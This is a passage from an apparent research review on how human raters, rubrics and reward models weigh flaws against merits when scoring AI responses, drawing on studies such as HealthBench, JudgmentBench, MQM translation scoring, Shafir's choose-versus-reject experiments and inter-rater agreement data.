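If each response's score has a floor of zero, the fault lowers the score by 0.33 when the response has at least one merit and has no effect when it has none. Suppose half of a model's responses have only the first merit and the other half have only the fault. The model averages 0.13 if the floor applies to the average and 0.30 if it applies to each response. Eliminating the fault would raise the 0.13 to 0.30 but leave the other average unchanged. A floor on each response therefore removes the penalty from the worst responses, where another fault may be most dangerous.

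This may affect comparisons between models. Ravichandran and colleagues evaluated their own company's medical assistant on 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations and reported a score of 0.68, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If OpenAI put a floor only on GPT-5's average, rather than on each conversation's score, part of the gap may come from the scoring rule.

Rewording a criterion also changes the scores, because only positive points count in the denominator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* converts every deduction in HealthBench into a reward for avoiding the fault. In the example, the total becomes 9 + 6 + 5 = 20. A response with the first merit scores 14/20 = 0.70 without the fault and 9/20 = 0.45 with it, so the fault now lowers the score by 0.25 instead of 0.33. The first merit's value shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.60 to 0.45, so the fault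 still has five-ninths of the merit's weight. Akyürek and colleagues get the same result by measuring each score from the lowest one possible. The change matters when someone averages scores across rubrics, because it shrinks differences most in the rubrics with the largest deductions.

Some projects set the ratio between faults and strengths themselves. In three of its five dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives a response all of a criterion's points for meeting it, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission, and subtracts half for an error. Whether this scheme weights faults more than strengths depends on which score is treated as neutral. If an omission is neutral, a strength counts twice as much as an error. But a patient may expect complete and correct advice. If that is neutral, an omission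 loses the full value of the criterion, an error loses one and a half times as much, and nothing earns a reward.

### Translation scores that count only errors

Researchers who evaluate machine translation often give no points for merits. In a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark the errors in each segment of text, usually a sentence, and classify them by type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) applied MQM to translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. It deducted 5 points for a major error, such as a mistranslated word, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. A perfect translation scored zero, so an elegant phrase couldn't make up for a mistake elsewhere.

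MQM therefore counts faults and ignores merits, but this choice wasn't based on measuring what translators think. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. Ignoring merits may also make more sense for translation than for chatbots, because the original text determines what a translation should contain, whereas an answer to a question can always include another useful idea.

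A separate group of professional translators gave the same translations a single overall rating from 0 to 6. Their ranking of the systems was nearly the same as the ranking by errors. Among ten sets of German translations, three by people and seven by machines, the two rankings differed only in the order of the sixth and seventh. For the ten sets of English translations, they were identical except for a tie. We might expect larger differences if merits had mattered much to these translators.

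This agreement is weak evidence that merits don't count, since good translators presumably both make fewer errors and write better. The overall scale also gave translators no way to reward anything beyond the absence of errors, because its top rating meant perfect meaning and grammar.

The size of the ratings provides a slightly better test. From the best German machine translation to the worst, the error score rose from 2.02 to 2.99 and the overall rating fell from 3.95 to 3.32, or about 0.65 for each error point. At that rate, the best human translation, which had an error score of 0.75, would be rated about 4.8. The translators gave it 5.2, so they may have rewarded something that the error score left out. But another of the human translations got almost exactly the predicted rating, and so did both human translations from Chinese when their ratings were predicted in the same way. If these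 translators gave credit for merits, they didn't do so consistently.

Crowdworkers who used the same 0–6 scale disagreed with the professionals, ranking one of the human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked it second by either method. The crowdworkers may have missed errors in the machine translations, or noticed them and liked the text anyway.

### When lawyers score and when they choose

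The points that experts assign might still not match what experts prefer when they compare two answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this with 51 lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to a motion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with a rubric or chose the better version in each possible pair. Other legal experts had written the rubrics, which awarded points for substance, structure and style and deducted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

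For each task, Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a full reversal. The average was 0.908 for pairwise choices and only 0.150 for rubrics. The two methods differed less on individual judgments. Lawyers chose the version intended to be better in 66.9% of pairs, and that version scored higher on the rubrics in 54.2%, counting ties as half. Combining judgments widens the gap because even a modest majority in each pair produces the correct ranking.

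If deductions for faults had distorted the rubric scores, removing them should have raised the share of tasks in which the better level had the higher average score. An appendix gives this share with and without deductions. It also gives both figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which graded the documents with the same rubrics.

| Correct order | Lawyers, all points | Lawyers, no deductions | GPT-5.4, all points | GPT-5.4, no deductions |
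|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% | 63% | 50% | 73% |
| Excellent above good | 53% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 63% | 37% | 83% |

Removing the deductions from the lawyers' rubrics put the documents in the right order in at most two more of the 30 tasks. The problem seems to have been the positive criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared two documents of different quality on a single positive criterion, both earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. For example, if a criterion gives points only for mentioning a deadline, a memo that explains the deadline better earns no more than one that just mentions it.

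For GPT-5.4, deductions put the excellent documents slightly behind the intermediate ones. The average intermediate document earned 9.4 points and lost 1.9, for a net score of 7.5. The average excellent document earned 10.3 points but lost 3.0, for a net score of 7.3.

The grading instructions help explain this. GPT-5.4 had to award points for each strength only once, but multiply each deduction by the number of times the fault occurred. A document can therefore lose points three times for citing three invented cases, but may earn points only once for making three perceptive arguments. This rule gives faults more weight than strengths even if the experts assigned both the same number of points. Excellent documents were also typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, which gave them more room for faults. They lost only about 1.6 times as many points, so they probably had fewer faults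 per page.

The pairwise choices are an imperfect standard for judging the rubrics, because the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then asked some of the lawyers to compare the documents again. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in 43.7% of the new ones. If length helps one document as much as it hurts the other, it accounts for about 66% of the excellent document's original advantage over chance. The lawyers may have been partly rewarding thoroughness, since longer documents can contain more analysis, and the replacements may also have been better than the originals in other ways.

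Researchers could use the released documents to test more directly whether the points match lawyers' preferences. They could score both documents in each pair with the rubric, then use the points earned, the points lost and the difference in length to predict which document the lawyer chose. If losing a point changed a document's odds of being chosen more than earning one did, the rubric would understate how heavily lawyers penalize faults.

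## Does the form of the rating task change how much flaws weigh?

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* ranked documents much more accurately by choosing between them than by scoring them, so the form of a task can change the result even when similar experts judge the same material. The wording of a question might matter too. Some psychologists think that people look for merits when they choose an option and for flaws when they reject one. If raters do this, how much flaws weigh relative to merits depends partly on whether researchers ask for the better or the worse of two responses, even though both questions should reveal the same preference.

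### Awarding and denying custody

In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir (1993) gave people a choice between an "enriched" option, with strong merits and clear flaws, and an "impoverished" one, with few of either. In one problem, participants imagined they were on a jury deciding which divorced parent should have sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life.

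One group chose which of two parents should get custody, and 64% chose Parent B. A second group chose which parent should be denied custody, and 55% chose B, rather than the 36% expected if choosing and rejecting were opposites. Shafir explains this by *compatibility*, meaning that people give more weight to whatever fits the task, so merits weigh more when they choose and flaws when they reject.

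In preference data, the same effect could change whether flaws weigh more or less than merits. Suppose raters compare a response that has one merit and one flaw with a plain response that has neither. When they look for the better response, the merit has a weight of 1.2 and the flaw 0.8, and when they look for the worse one, these weights are swapped. Then 60% of raters would call the mixed response better if asked which is better, and 60% would call it worse if asked which is worse.

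### A disputed effect

Shafir found the pattern in all eight problems he tried, but later studies found it less consistently. *Many labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 published findings with participants from 36 countries and territories, did not reproduce his result for the custody problem. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) then repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people online. Two problems gave results like Shafir's, two gave opposite results and four showed no clear effect.

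The table covers the seven problems with two options. It shows the percentage of people in one group who chose the enriched option and the percentage in the other group who rejected it. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Problem | Shafir: chose, rejected | Replication: chose, rejected | Rejections expected with 23% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64, 55 | 54, 48 | 48 |
| Holiday | 67, 48 | 44, 51 | 53 |
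| University course | 75, 35 | 55, 41 | 48 |
| First lottery | 75, 50 | 82, 31 | 33 |
| Second lottery | 77, 40 | 85, 33 | 31 |
| Ice cream | 72, 45 | 56, 47 | 47 |
| Election candidate | 21, 92 | 9, 71 | 72 |

Chandrashekar and colleagues favour *accentuation*, an explanation that Wedell proposed in 1997. On this account, people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give every difference between the options more weight when choosing. Preferences should then be more extreme in the choosing group, whichever option people prefer. The election problem fits this well, since 91% of the choosing group passed over the enriched candidate but only 71% of the rejecting group rejected that candidate. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, a commentary on the replication, also supports this explanation.

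People could produce much the same numbers by mistake, if some of those told to reject an option named the one they liked. The last column shows the rejection rates we would expect if 23% of the rejecting group did this and the choosing group made no mistakes. These rates are within about 3 percentage points of the actual results for every problem except the course. The 23% is a value that fits the data, so the match isn't an independent test. But it does mean the replication provides little evidence about whether people look for different things when they reject.

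Shafir disputes that the replication was a fair test. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) asked people to rate the parents' attributes again. Several once-neutral attributes, such as average working hours, now seemed quite positive, so Parent A was no longer a neutral option. They then wrote a new custody problem with attributes that current participants rated as intended. Among its 552 participants, 71% of those asked to award custody chose the enriched parent, as did 57% of those asked to deny it. Mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this, because two-thirds of those asked to deny custody would have had to name the wrong parent. In another version, with 564 people, the two percentages added up to 119%.

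The new results suggest that compatibility can affect choices between a plain option and one whose strong merits and flaws roughly balance. Ordinary pairs of AI responses may seldom look like that, because two competent chatbots often give similar answers, and one answer may simply be better.

If accentuation is the right explanation, asking which response is better would increase the weights of flaws and merits by the same factor, compared with asking which is worse, so the ratio between them would stay the same. If compatibility affects raters, the ratio would depend on the question, and researchers would need to say which question they asked when they report it.

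### Picking the more harmful response

Most projects ask raters to pick the better response, but Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset used two questions (Bai et al., 2022). Some crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of its two responses. Others, working as a *red team*, tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Training a reward model for harmlessness therefore requires treating the response they didn't pick as the preferred one.

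HH-RLHF's raters seemed to dislike both engaging with violent or illegal requests and deflecting the question. This may be partly because different people were answering different questions, and possibly none of them disliked both. A worker who wants help has reason to mark down a response that deflects. A worker looking for the more harmful response will pick the one that engages, and the dataset will record that pick as the losing response.

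Asking workers which response is more harmful isn't quite the same as asking them to reject one of two options, because it directs their attention to a single attribute. A worker who follows the instruction should ignore how clear or well-informed a response is, so merits would have almost no weight, but only because workers weren't asked about them. The two halves of the dataset also contain different conversations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the question. To do that, researchers would have to ask separate groups about the same pairs of responses, giving each of the two questions to one group and "Which response is worse?" to a third.

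Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, suspect that asking raters only which response is better has a drawback. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are words or other pieces of text, such as word fragments, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The researchers then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are.

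Scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones, so the models distinguished good from very good things more sharply than bad from very bad things. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when prompted for the best thing ever. When they were prompted for the worst thing ever, the average pattern reversed, although only five models were more sensitive to negative words.

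Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models' sensitivity depends on framing, as people's does. They suggest that asking raters for the better response may bias reward models towards distinctions among positive words and leave them less able to tell bad responses apart. This suggestion about raters is a conjecture, because the experiment changed the user's prompt, not the question raters answered to produce the training data.

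Another, simpler explanation is that the reward models may distinguish more finely among answers that fit the question. "Murder" and "delay" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently. For the worst thing ever, "murder" is a sensible answer and "delay" is a weak one. A negative word isn't necessarily a flaw in a response, so the slopes don't measure how much flaws and merits weigh.

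The conjecture also requires raters to answer the two questions inconsistently. If everyone who prefers A also names B as the worse response, the two questions produce identical training data. As human evidence, Christian and colleagues cite a choice between a safe holiday destination and an exciting one with more drawbacks, as in Shafir's holiday problem. Even in the original study, slightly under half of the participants cancelled the exciting destination, and the replication found no clear difference between choosing and cancelling.

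### Judging responses separately or together

Tasks also differ in whether people weigh good things directly against bad ones. In *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010), McGraw, Larsen and colleagues tried to explain why losses usually count for more than gains in choices but often not in ratings of feelings. Losses outweighed gains in people's feelings when the task encouraged them to compare the two directly. The difference disappeared in tasks that discouraged the comparison, particularly those with a single scale from very negative to very positive.

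McGraw and colleagues argue that people naturally compare a loss with other losses and a gain with other gains. Someone might rate losing $50 as moderately bad for a loss and winning $50 as moderately good for a gain. The two ratings are equally far from the midpoint, but a step on the negative side may represent a stronger feeling than one on the positive side.

Absolute ratings of AI responses could hide an asymmetry in the same way. A rater might give 2 out of 5 to a response with a wrong date and 4 to a response with a useful example, because the mistake and the merit are both fairly ordinary. With 3 as the neutral point, the two seem to have equal weight. But if the rater had to choose between a plain response and one with both the wrong date and the example, they might choose the plain one because of the date.

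This prediction is strongest for pairs in which a flaw competes with a merit, and many pairwise comparisons don't have that form. A rater who compares a plain response with a damaged copy only has to consider a flaw, and one who compares it with an improved copy only has to consider a merit. The design with two edited copies could therefore miss an asymmetry that appears only when people weigh a flaw against a merit. Researchers could test for this by adding a comparison between the plain response and a copy with both changes. If that copy does worse than the two separate weights predict, the cause could also be negativity dominance, so they would need absolute ratings of the same responses as well.

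The same argument casts some doubt on Anderson's experiment, which used separate ratings to match good and bad personality traits. If the people who supplied those ratings compared bad traits only with other bad traits, the bad traits may have been more extreme than their ratings suggested. They would then have affected readers of a full description more than the matched good traits did, even if readers gave equal weight to equally extreme good and bad traits.

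AI judges can be just as sensitive to the form of the task. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked language models how winning or losing money would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When nine models trained to follow instructions rated each amount in a separate prompt, eight rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom.

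They also had two of the models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the amounts in one prompt. GPT-5 Nano then rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. In a similar task about share prices, the difference disappeared for both models. Marks and Vollberg note that people rated gains and losses about equally in the original version of the gambling task. None of these tasks involved judging the quality of AI responses, but the results give developers a reason not to assume that a model weighs flaws the same way when it scores one response at a time as when it compares two.

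### Priorities in the instructions

Developers sometimes tell raters what should count most, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to generally put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still rank a much more helpful response first if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. When labelling training data, however, raters had to put helpfulness to the user first.

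Under these rules, the same rater could forgive a small error when labeling training data and penalize the same error during the evaluation. Within the evaluation, a slight inaccuracy would matter in advice about a drug dose but might not in a helpful recipe. If a regression pooled all these judgments, its estimate of how much flaws weigh would partly depend on how many medical questions OpenAI had included.

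A rule that gives truthfulness priority should count an improvement in truthfulness as much as an equal decline, but it acts mainly as a penalty for errors because most responses can't be much more truthful than an accurate plain answer and can be much less truthful. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, which put correctness ahead of clarity, probably have the same effect. To learn what raters would do without such a rule, a project would have to collect some judgments before showing the raters its priorities.

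### When both answers are bad

On Arena, users can vote for either response, call them equally good or say that both are bad. The Bradley–Terry model needs a winner, so researchers often drop "both are bad" votes, as Li and colleagues did, or count them as ordinary ties. Either way, they lose the information that the user judged both responses to be below the neutral point.

Dropping these votes can also make merits seem to matter more than they do. Suppose two responses contain the same dangerous error, but one also has a helpful example. Of 100 users, 70 say both are bad because of the error, 20 prefer the response with the example, and 10 prefer the other. Without the 70 votes, the response with the example wins two-thirds of the time, and the example gets a weight of about 0.7. If each of the 70 votes counts as half a win for each response, it wins 55% of the time, and the example's weight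 falls to 0.2.

For such pairs, asking which response is worse might be more informative. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* reports that the usual differences between selecting and rejecting reversed when all the options were negative. People exaggerated the differences between options more when they selected between good ones or rejected bad ones. Users who say that both responses are bad could therefore be asked which is worse. Their answers would help separate serious flaws from less serious ones, which a reward model needs to distinguish to steer a chatbot away from its worst responses.

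### Raters who miss a swapped choice

These comparisons all assume that a rater's choice reflects a reasonably stable preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by asking 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus, but after the swap praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet.

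Explanations like this are poor evidence of which flaws and merits determined a choice. A count of the faults and strengths mentioned in the explanations for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, might partly reflect what raters could think of to say afterwards. But participants who missed a swap didn't necessarily make their original choice arbitrarily. They may have had a preference and forgotten the details, since the responses were unfamiliar and they couldn't see them side by side when they wrote their explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that the labels recorded in ordinary projects are wrong, because those projects don't swap choices.

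Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is more direct evidence of instability. The dataset's own researchers and annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time. If some of Wu's pairs came from the red-team conversations, the change from asking which response was "more harmful" to asking which was "better" could explain part of the disagreement.

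Unstable labels can distort the ratio of flaw weights to merit weights, and the direction depends on which labels are unstable. For example, if a severe flaw has a weight of 2.0 and a mild merit has a weight of 0.5, the ratio is four to one. Reversing one label in six at random shrinks the weights to about 1.1 and 0.33 and lowers the ratio to 3.4. If only the close calls involving the merit are unstable, the flaw keeps its weight of 2.0 and the ratio rises to about six.

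The second case may be more realistic. Wu found that language models were more likely to accept a swapped choice when their first preference was weak, and the same may be true of people. Developers might not notice the damage, because they usually test a reward model by how often it picks the response that raters preferred. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on this test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

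### Raters under strain

Working conditions could also change what raters reward. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit to test whether distressed raters judge differently. They rely on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but have no data from raters who compare responses, so the effect is a hypothesis. It would be worth testing in tasks like the red-team work for HH-RLHF, where workers deliberately sought out harmful responses.

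Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters to prefer replies that acknowledge and validate a user's feelings at once and delay any advice. They don't predict that these raters will punish flaws more. The preference could mean that distressed raters give validation more weight as a merit, or that distress moves their neutral point. A rater who has come to expect immediate comfort may see a calm, practical reply as cold and count it as flawed, when they would previously have considered it neutral.

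Collecting more judgments won't remove a shift that many raters share. In one illustration, 20% of judgments come from distressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a validating reply. This raises the overall preference for that reply by 3 points, however many raters take part. Similar working conditions can also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

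The audit would look for changes in raters' preferences during a work session, after distressing prompts, and at the same time across raters with the same employer. It could also include the plain response and its two edited copies. Each rater could judge one such set early in a shift and a comparable set late in it, with the order of the sets randomized. Researchers could then see whether strain changes how much raters penalize flaws, how much they reward merits, or both.

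## When flaws weigh more, are raters biased or drawing sound inferences?

A rested, consistent rater with no special dislike of errors may still penalize a flaw more than they reward an equally large merit. If the rater can't check the whole answer, the heavier penalty may reflect a sound inference from the flaw's diagnosticity, meaning how much it reveals about the rest of the answer.

### What one error reveals

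Suppose an answer comes either from a reliable source, which gets 2% of its claims wrong, or from a sloppy one, which gets 20% wrong. The rater considers the two equally likely and checks three claims. The chance of finding exactly one error is:

reliable source: 3 × 0.02 × 0.98² ≈ 0.058

sloppy source: 3 × 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.384

By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, finding one error in the three claims raises the chance that the source is sloppy from 50% to 0.384/(0.384 + 0.058) ≈ 87%. A careful source has a 0.98³ ≈ 0.94 chance of getting all three right, and a sloppy source has a 0.80³ ≈ 0.51 chance, so finding no errors lowers the chance that the source is sloppy only to 35%. The error changes the rater's estimate by 37 points and the clean check changes it by 15, although the rater applies the same rule to both.

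Errors have more effect here because they are less common. The rater finds no errors 73% of the time, one error 22% of the time and more than one 5% of the time. Weighted by these chances, the rises and falls cancel out, so on average this rater doesn't become more suspicious of answers.

Suppose the rater checks three of the answer's ten claims. The rater should expect about 0.6 errors among the other seven if all three are correct, and about 1.2 if one is wrong. Finding one error therefore raises the expected total by about 1.65, which includes the error itself and about 0.65 more among the unchecked claims. A researcher who knew that the other nine claims were correct might think the rater was overreacting. Some halo effects may be inferences of this kind.

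Sound inference gives merits more weight than flaws when good answers are rare and hard to fake. Suppose 10% of attempts at a difficult proof come from strong solvers. Strong solvers make a slip in 10% of their attempts, and weak solvers in 20%. Strong solvers find an elegant key step in 20% of attempts, and weak solvers in only 1%. A slip lowers the chance that the solver is strong from 10% to 5%, while the elegant step raises it to 69%. If slips and elegant steps are independent, even an attempt with both probably comes from a strong solver (53%). But if weak solvers produced the step in 10% of attempts by copying it from a textbook, seeing it would raise the chance only to 18%.

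People who reason well from what they see can still end up too pessimistic if bad experiences stop them from seeing more. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot that answers well half the time. The 50 who get a good answer keep using it and learn its true quality, while the 50 who get a bad answer leave and never correct their low opinion. Denrell calls this the hot stove effect in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024). He proves that the effect persists when people use a disappointing option less often without abandoning it, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule underestimate an option's value. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) similarly argues that a rational person may stop experimenting while still overestimating the chance of a rare, bad outcome.

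This applies more to users, who can leave, than to paid raters, who have to judge whatever they are assigned. But a rater who stops reading at the first serious error may also miss the merits further down.

### When a flaw costs more than a merit gains

A heavier penalty can also reflect that a flaw would do more harm than a merit would do good. Suppose an answer about a medicine gives the wrong dose, and 5% of readers would follow it and each suffer 1,000 units of harm. The answer's clear explanation would help 80% of readers by 10 units each. The expected loss is 50 units per reader and the expected gain is 8, so a rater who cares about readers should weigh the wrong dose about six times as heavily as the explanation. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong doses, the expected loss falls to 5, and the explanation should count for more than the error.

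The penalty should therefore depend on the harm an error is likely to do. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), reviewers found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of answers from the medical model Med-PaLM but judged only 6.0% of all its answers potentially harmful. For answers written by clinicians, the figures were 1.4% and 6.5%. Many errors seem harmless, and an answer without errors can still be dangerous, perhaps because of what it leaves out.

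In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), a study of Med-PaLM 2, physicians judged separately which of two answers could cause more severe harm and which was more likely to cause harm. If researchers also asked which answer the physicians preferred overall, they could test whether the penalty for an error rises with the harm it might do.

### Is it easier to say what is wrong?

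Raters also have good reason to weigh flaws more heavily if they can identify flaws more reliably than merits. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time about whether an answer has a certain flaw, and 70% of the time about whether it has a certain merit. If each feature is present half the time, the rater's verdict shifts the log-odds by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the flaw and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the merit. The flaw should then count about 2.6 times as much, even if the two matter equally.

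Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that judgments of what is wrong do have this advantage. People comparing responses weigh accuracy, tone, detail and much else, and the right amount of each depends on the others and on who is asking. Cheng thinks no amount of preference data can fully capture this, so models learn shortcuts such as agreeing with the user. Errors, by contrast, are discrete, and people can check each one separately. For example, "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false whoever asks. Each new prohibition also rules out more responses without readmitting any, so a long enough list of prohibitions should leave only acceptable responses.

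Cheng presents no new experiments and no data on how consistently raters judge flaws or merits, relying instead on other researchers' work on training. In Negative Sample Reinforcement, for example, developers penalize a model's wrong answers to maths problems without rewarding its right ones, and the model performs about as well as with standard methods. Penalties alone can therefore be enough to train a model, but the same check determines whether a maths answer is right or wrong, so neither label is more reliable than the other.

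Cheng also claims that an "undesirable" label carries more information than a "desirable" one, but that depends on how common each label is. If a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, learning that an answer is right provides about 4.3 bits of information (the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit). Learning that an answer is wrong provides about 0.07 bits.

The argument also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. A rater can prove that an answer contains an error by finding one false statement, but has to check every statement to prove that it contains none. However, a rater can also prove that an answer contains a brilliant step by finding just one. Proving something about one part of an answer is easier than proving it about every part, so the asymmetry favours flaws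 only if raters look for individual errors but count only complete correctness as a merit.

An answer can also obey a list of prohibitions and still be bad. "I can't help with that" breaks few prohibitions, yet Arena users heavily penalize refusals. A rule against unhelpful answers would exclude it, but raters would then have to judge helpfulness, which depends on context. Prohibitions can also conflict. Physicians judged that Med-PaLM 2 left out important information less often than human doctors did, but included inaccurate or irrelevant content more often. Cheng accepts that this approach may not suit helpfulness, creativity and tone, and recommends it mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency.

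### Do raters agree more about faults?

If faults are easier to identify, raters should agree about them more than about strengths. Several studies report agreement on both. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* covers 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease, and *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* covers 120 answers about a childhood bleeding disorder. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts judged artificial counselling sessions, and *SQuARe* (2023) collected responses to sensitive questions. The decimals are agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, and the percentages show how often raters fully agreed.

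| Subject | Faults | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | safety 0.85 | empathy 0.55; three measures of information quality 0.84–0.86 |
| Bleeding disorder | harmful misinformation 1.00 | empathy 0.51; completeness and comprehensibility 1.00 |
| Counselling | safety 91% | about 0.70 on most qualities |
| Sensitive questions | three kinds of unacceptable response, 31–39% | three kinds of acceptable response, 11%, 14% and 33% |

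In both medical studies, raters agreed much more about safety than about empathy, as Cheng would expect. But they agreed as much about other strengths as about safety, so agreement may depend on how definite the question is. The perfect scores for the bleeding disorder are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5. In *SQuARe*, annotators who agreed that a response was acceptable could still disagree about what kind of acceptable response it was.

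Physicians' ratings of individual Med-PaLM 2 answers are evidence in the other direction. Agreement among the physicians was above 0.8 on ten of twelve questions. The two exceptions were both questions about faults, one on whether the answer missed important content and the other on whether it included unnecessary information.

Rare faults complicate these comparisons because Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 responses as unsafe, with 3 responses marked by both. They agree on 96% of responses, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58. Kappa would be about the same, 0.60, if they agreed on only 80% of responses when judging a merit that each found in half of them.

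In *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, raters seldom deducted points and did so for different proposals, so their agreement on deductions was slightly below chance. *Graph2Counsel* reported only a percentage for safety for the same reason, and Finch and colleagues' margins of error were wide for the rarest faults. Rare merits cause the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the gap between simple agreement and kappa was largest for two models that answered correctly only 14% and 17% of the time.

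Agreement also varies widely by kind of fault. Physicians in the German study agreed on whether answers were correct with an average kappa of 0.61. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians who marked wrong steps in medical reasoning reached 0.69. Both figures exceed the 0.47 for overall helpfulness in Wang and colleagues' unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. But in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), agreement on whether an answer showed bias was only 0.26 in one dataset and 0.09 in another. In the first dataset, agreement was 0.32 for major bias and 0.09 for minor bias, so severe faults may be easier to agree on. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) also found modest or poor agreement about bias, depending on the statistic.

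Even the 0.69 may be too high as a measure of independent judgment, because both physicians saw the same proposed labels. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers gave translation raters a list of marked errors, some of them artificial. The typical rater kept 8.8% of the artificial errors in Chinese–English translations and 13.5% in English–German ones, and one rater kept 78.8%.

Faults aren't always easy to tell apart either. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) compared two annotators' labels for 400 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each marked as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The annotators labelled nearly the same number of responses harmful (162 and 170), but kappa was only 0.50. In one case, both thought a response was bad, but one called it harmful and the other called it unhelpful.

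Comparative judgments, which Cheng distrusts, aren't random. For each legal task and pair of quality levels, Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers. The choices matched 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer to testing whether faults make preferences more consistent. Annotators gave a reason for each choice, such as "more helpful" or "less harmful", but the link between reasons and agreement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.055).

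A fairer comparison would ask equally definite questions about equally common features. The same raters could judge whether an answer names a wrong dose and whether it names a correct warning sign, in a set where each occurs half the time. They could then answer two less definite questions, whether the answer is insensitive and whether it is kind. If agreement among raters differed more between the two pairs of questions than within them, definiteness would matter more to agreement than whether a question was about a flaw or a merit.

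### What would mark a bias

Giving negative information extra weight can be a valid heuristic, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), but it causes problems when the positive information is more relevant. A test for bias therefore needs a harmless, isolated flaw that the answer itself corrects. Raters must know the flaw is isolated, so that they can't infer anything from it about the rest of the answer, and the correction keeps readers from coming away with a false belief. If raters still penalize the flaw more than they reward a matching merit, none of these reasons justifies the difference.

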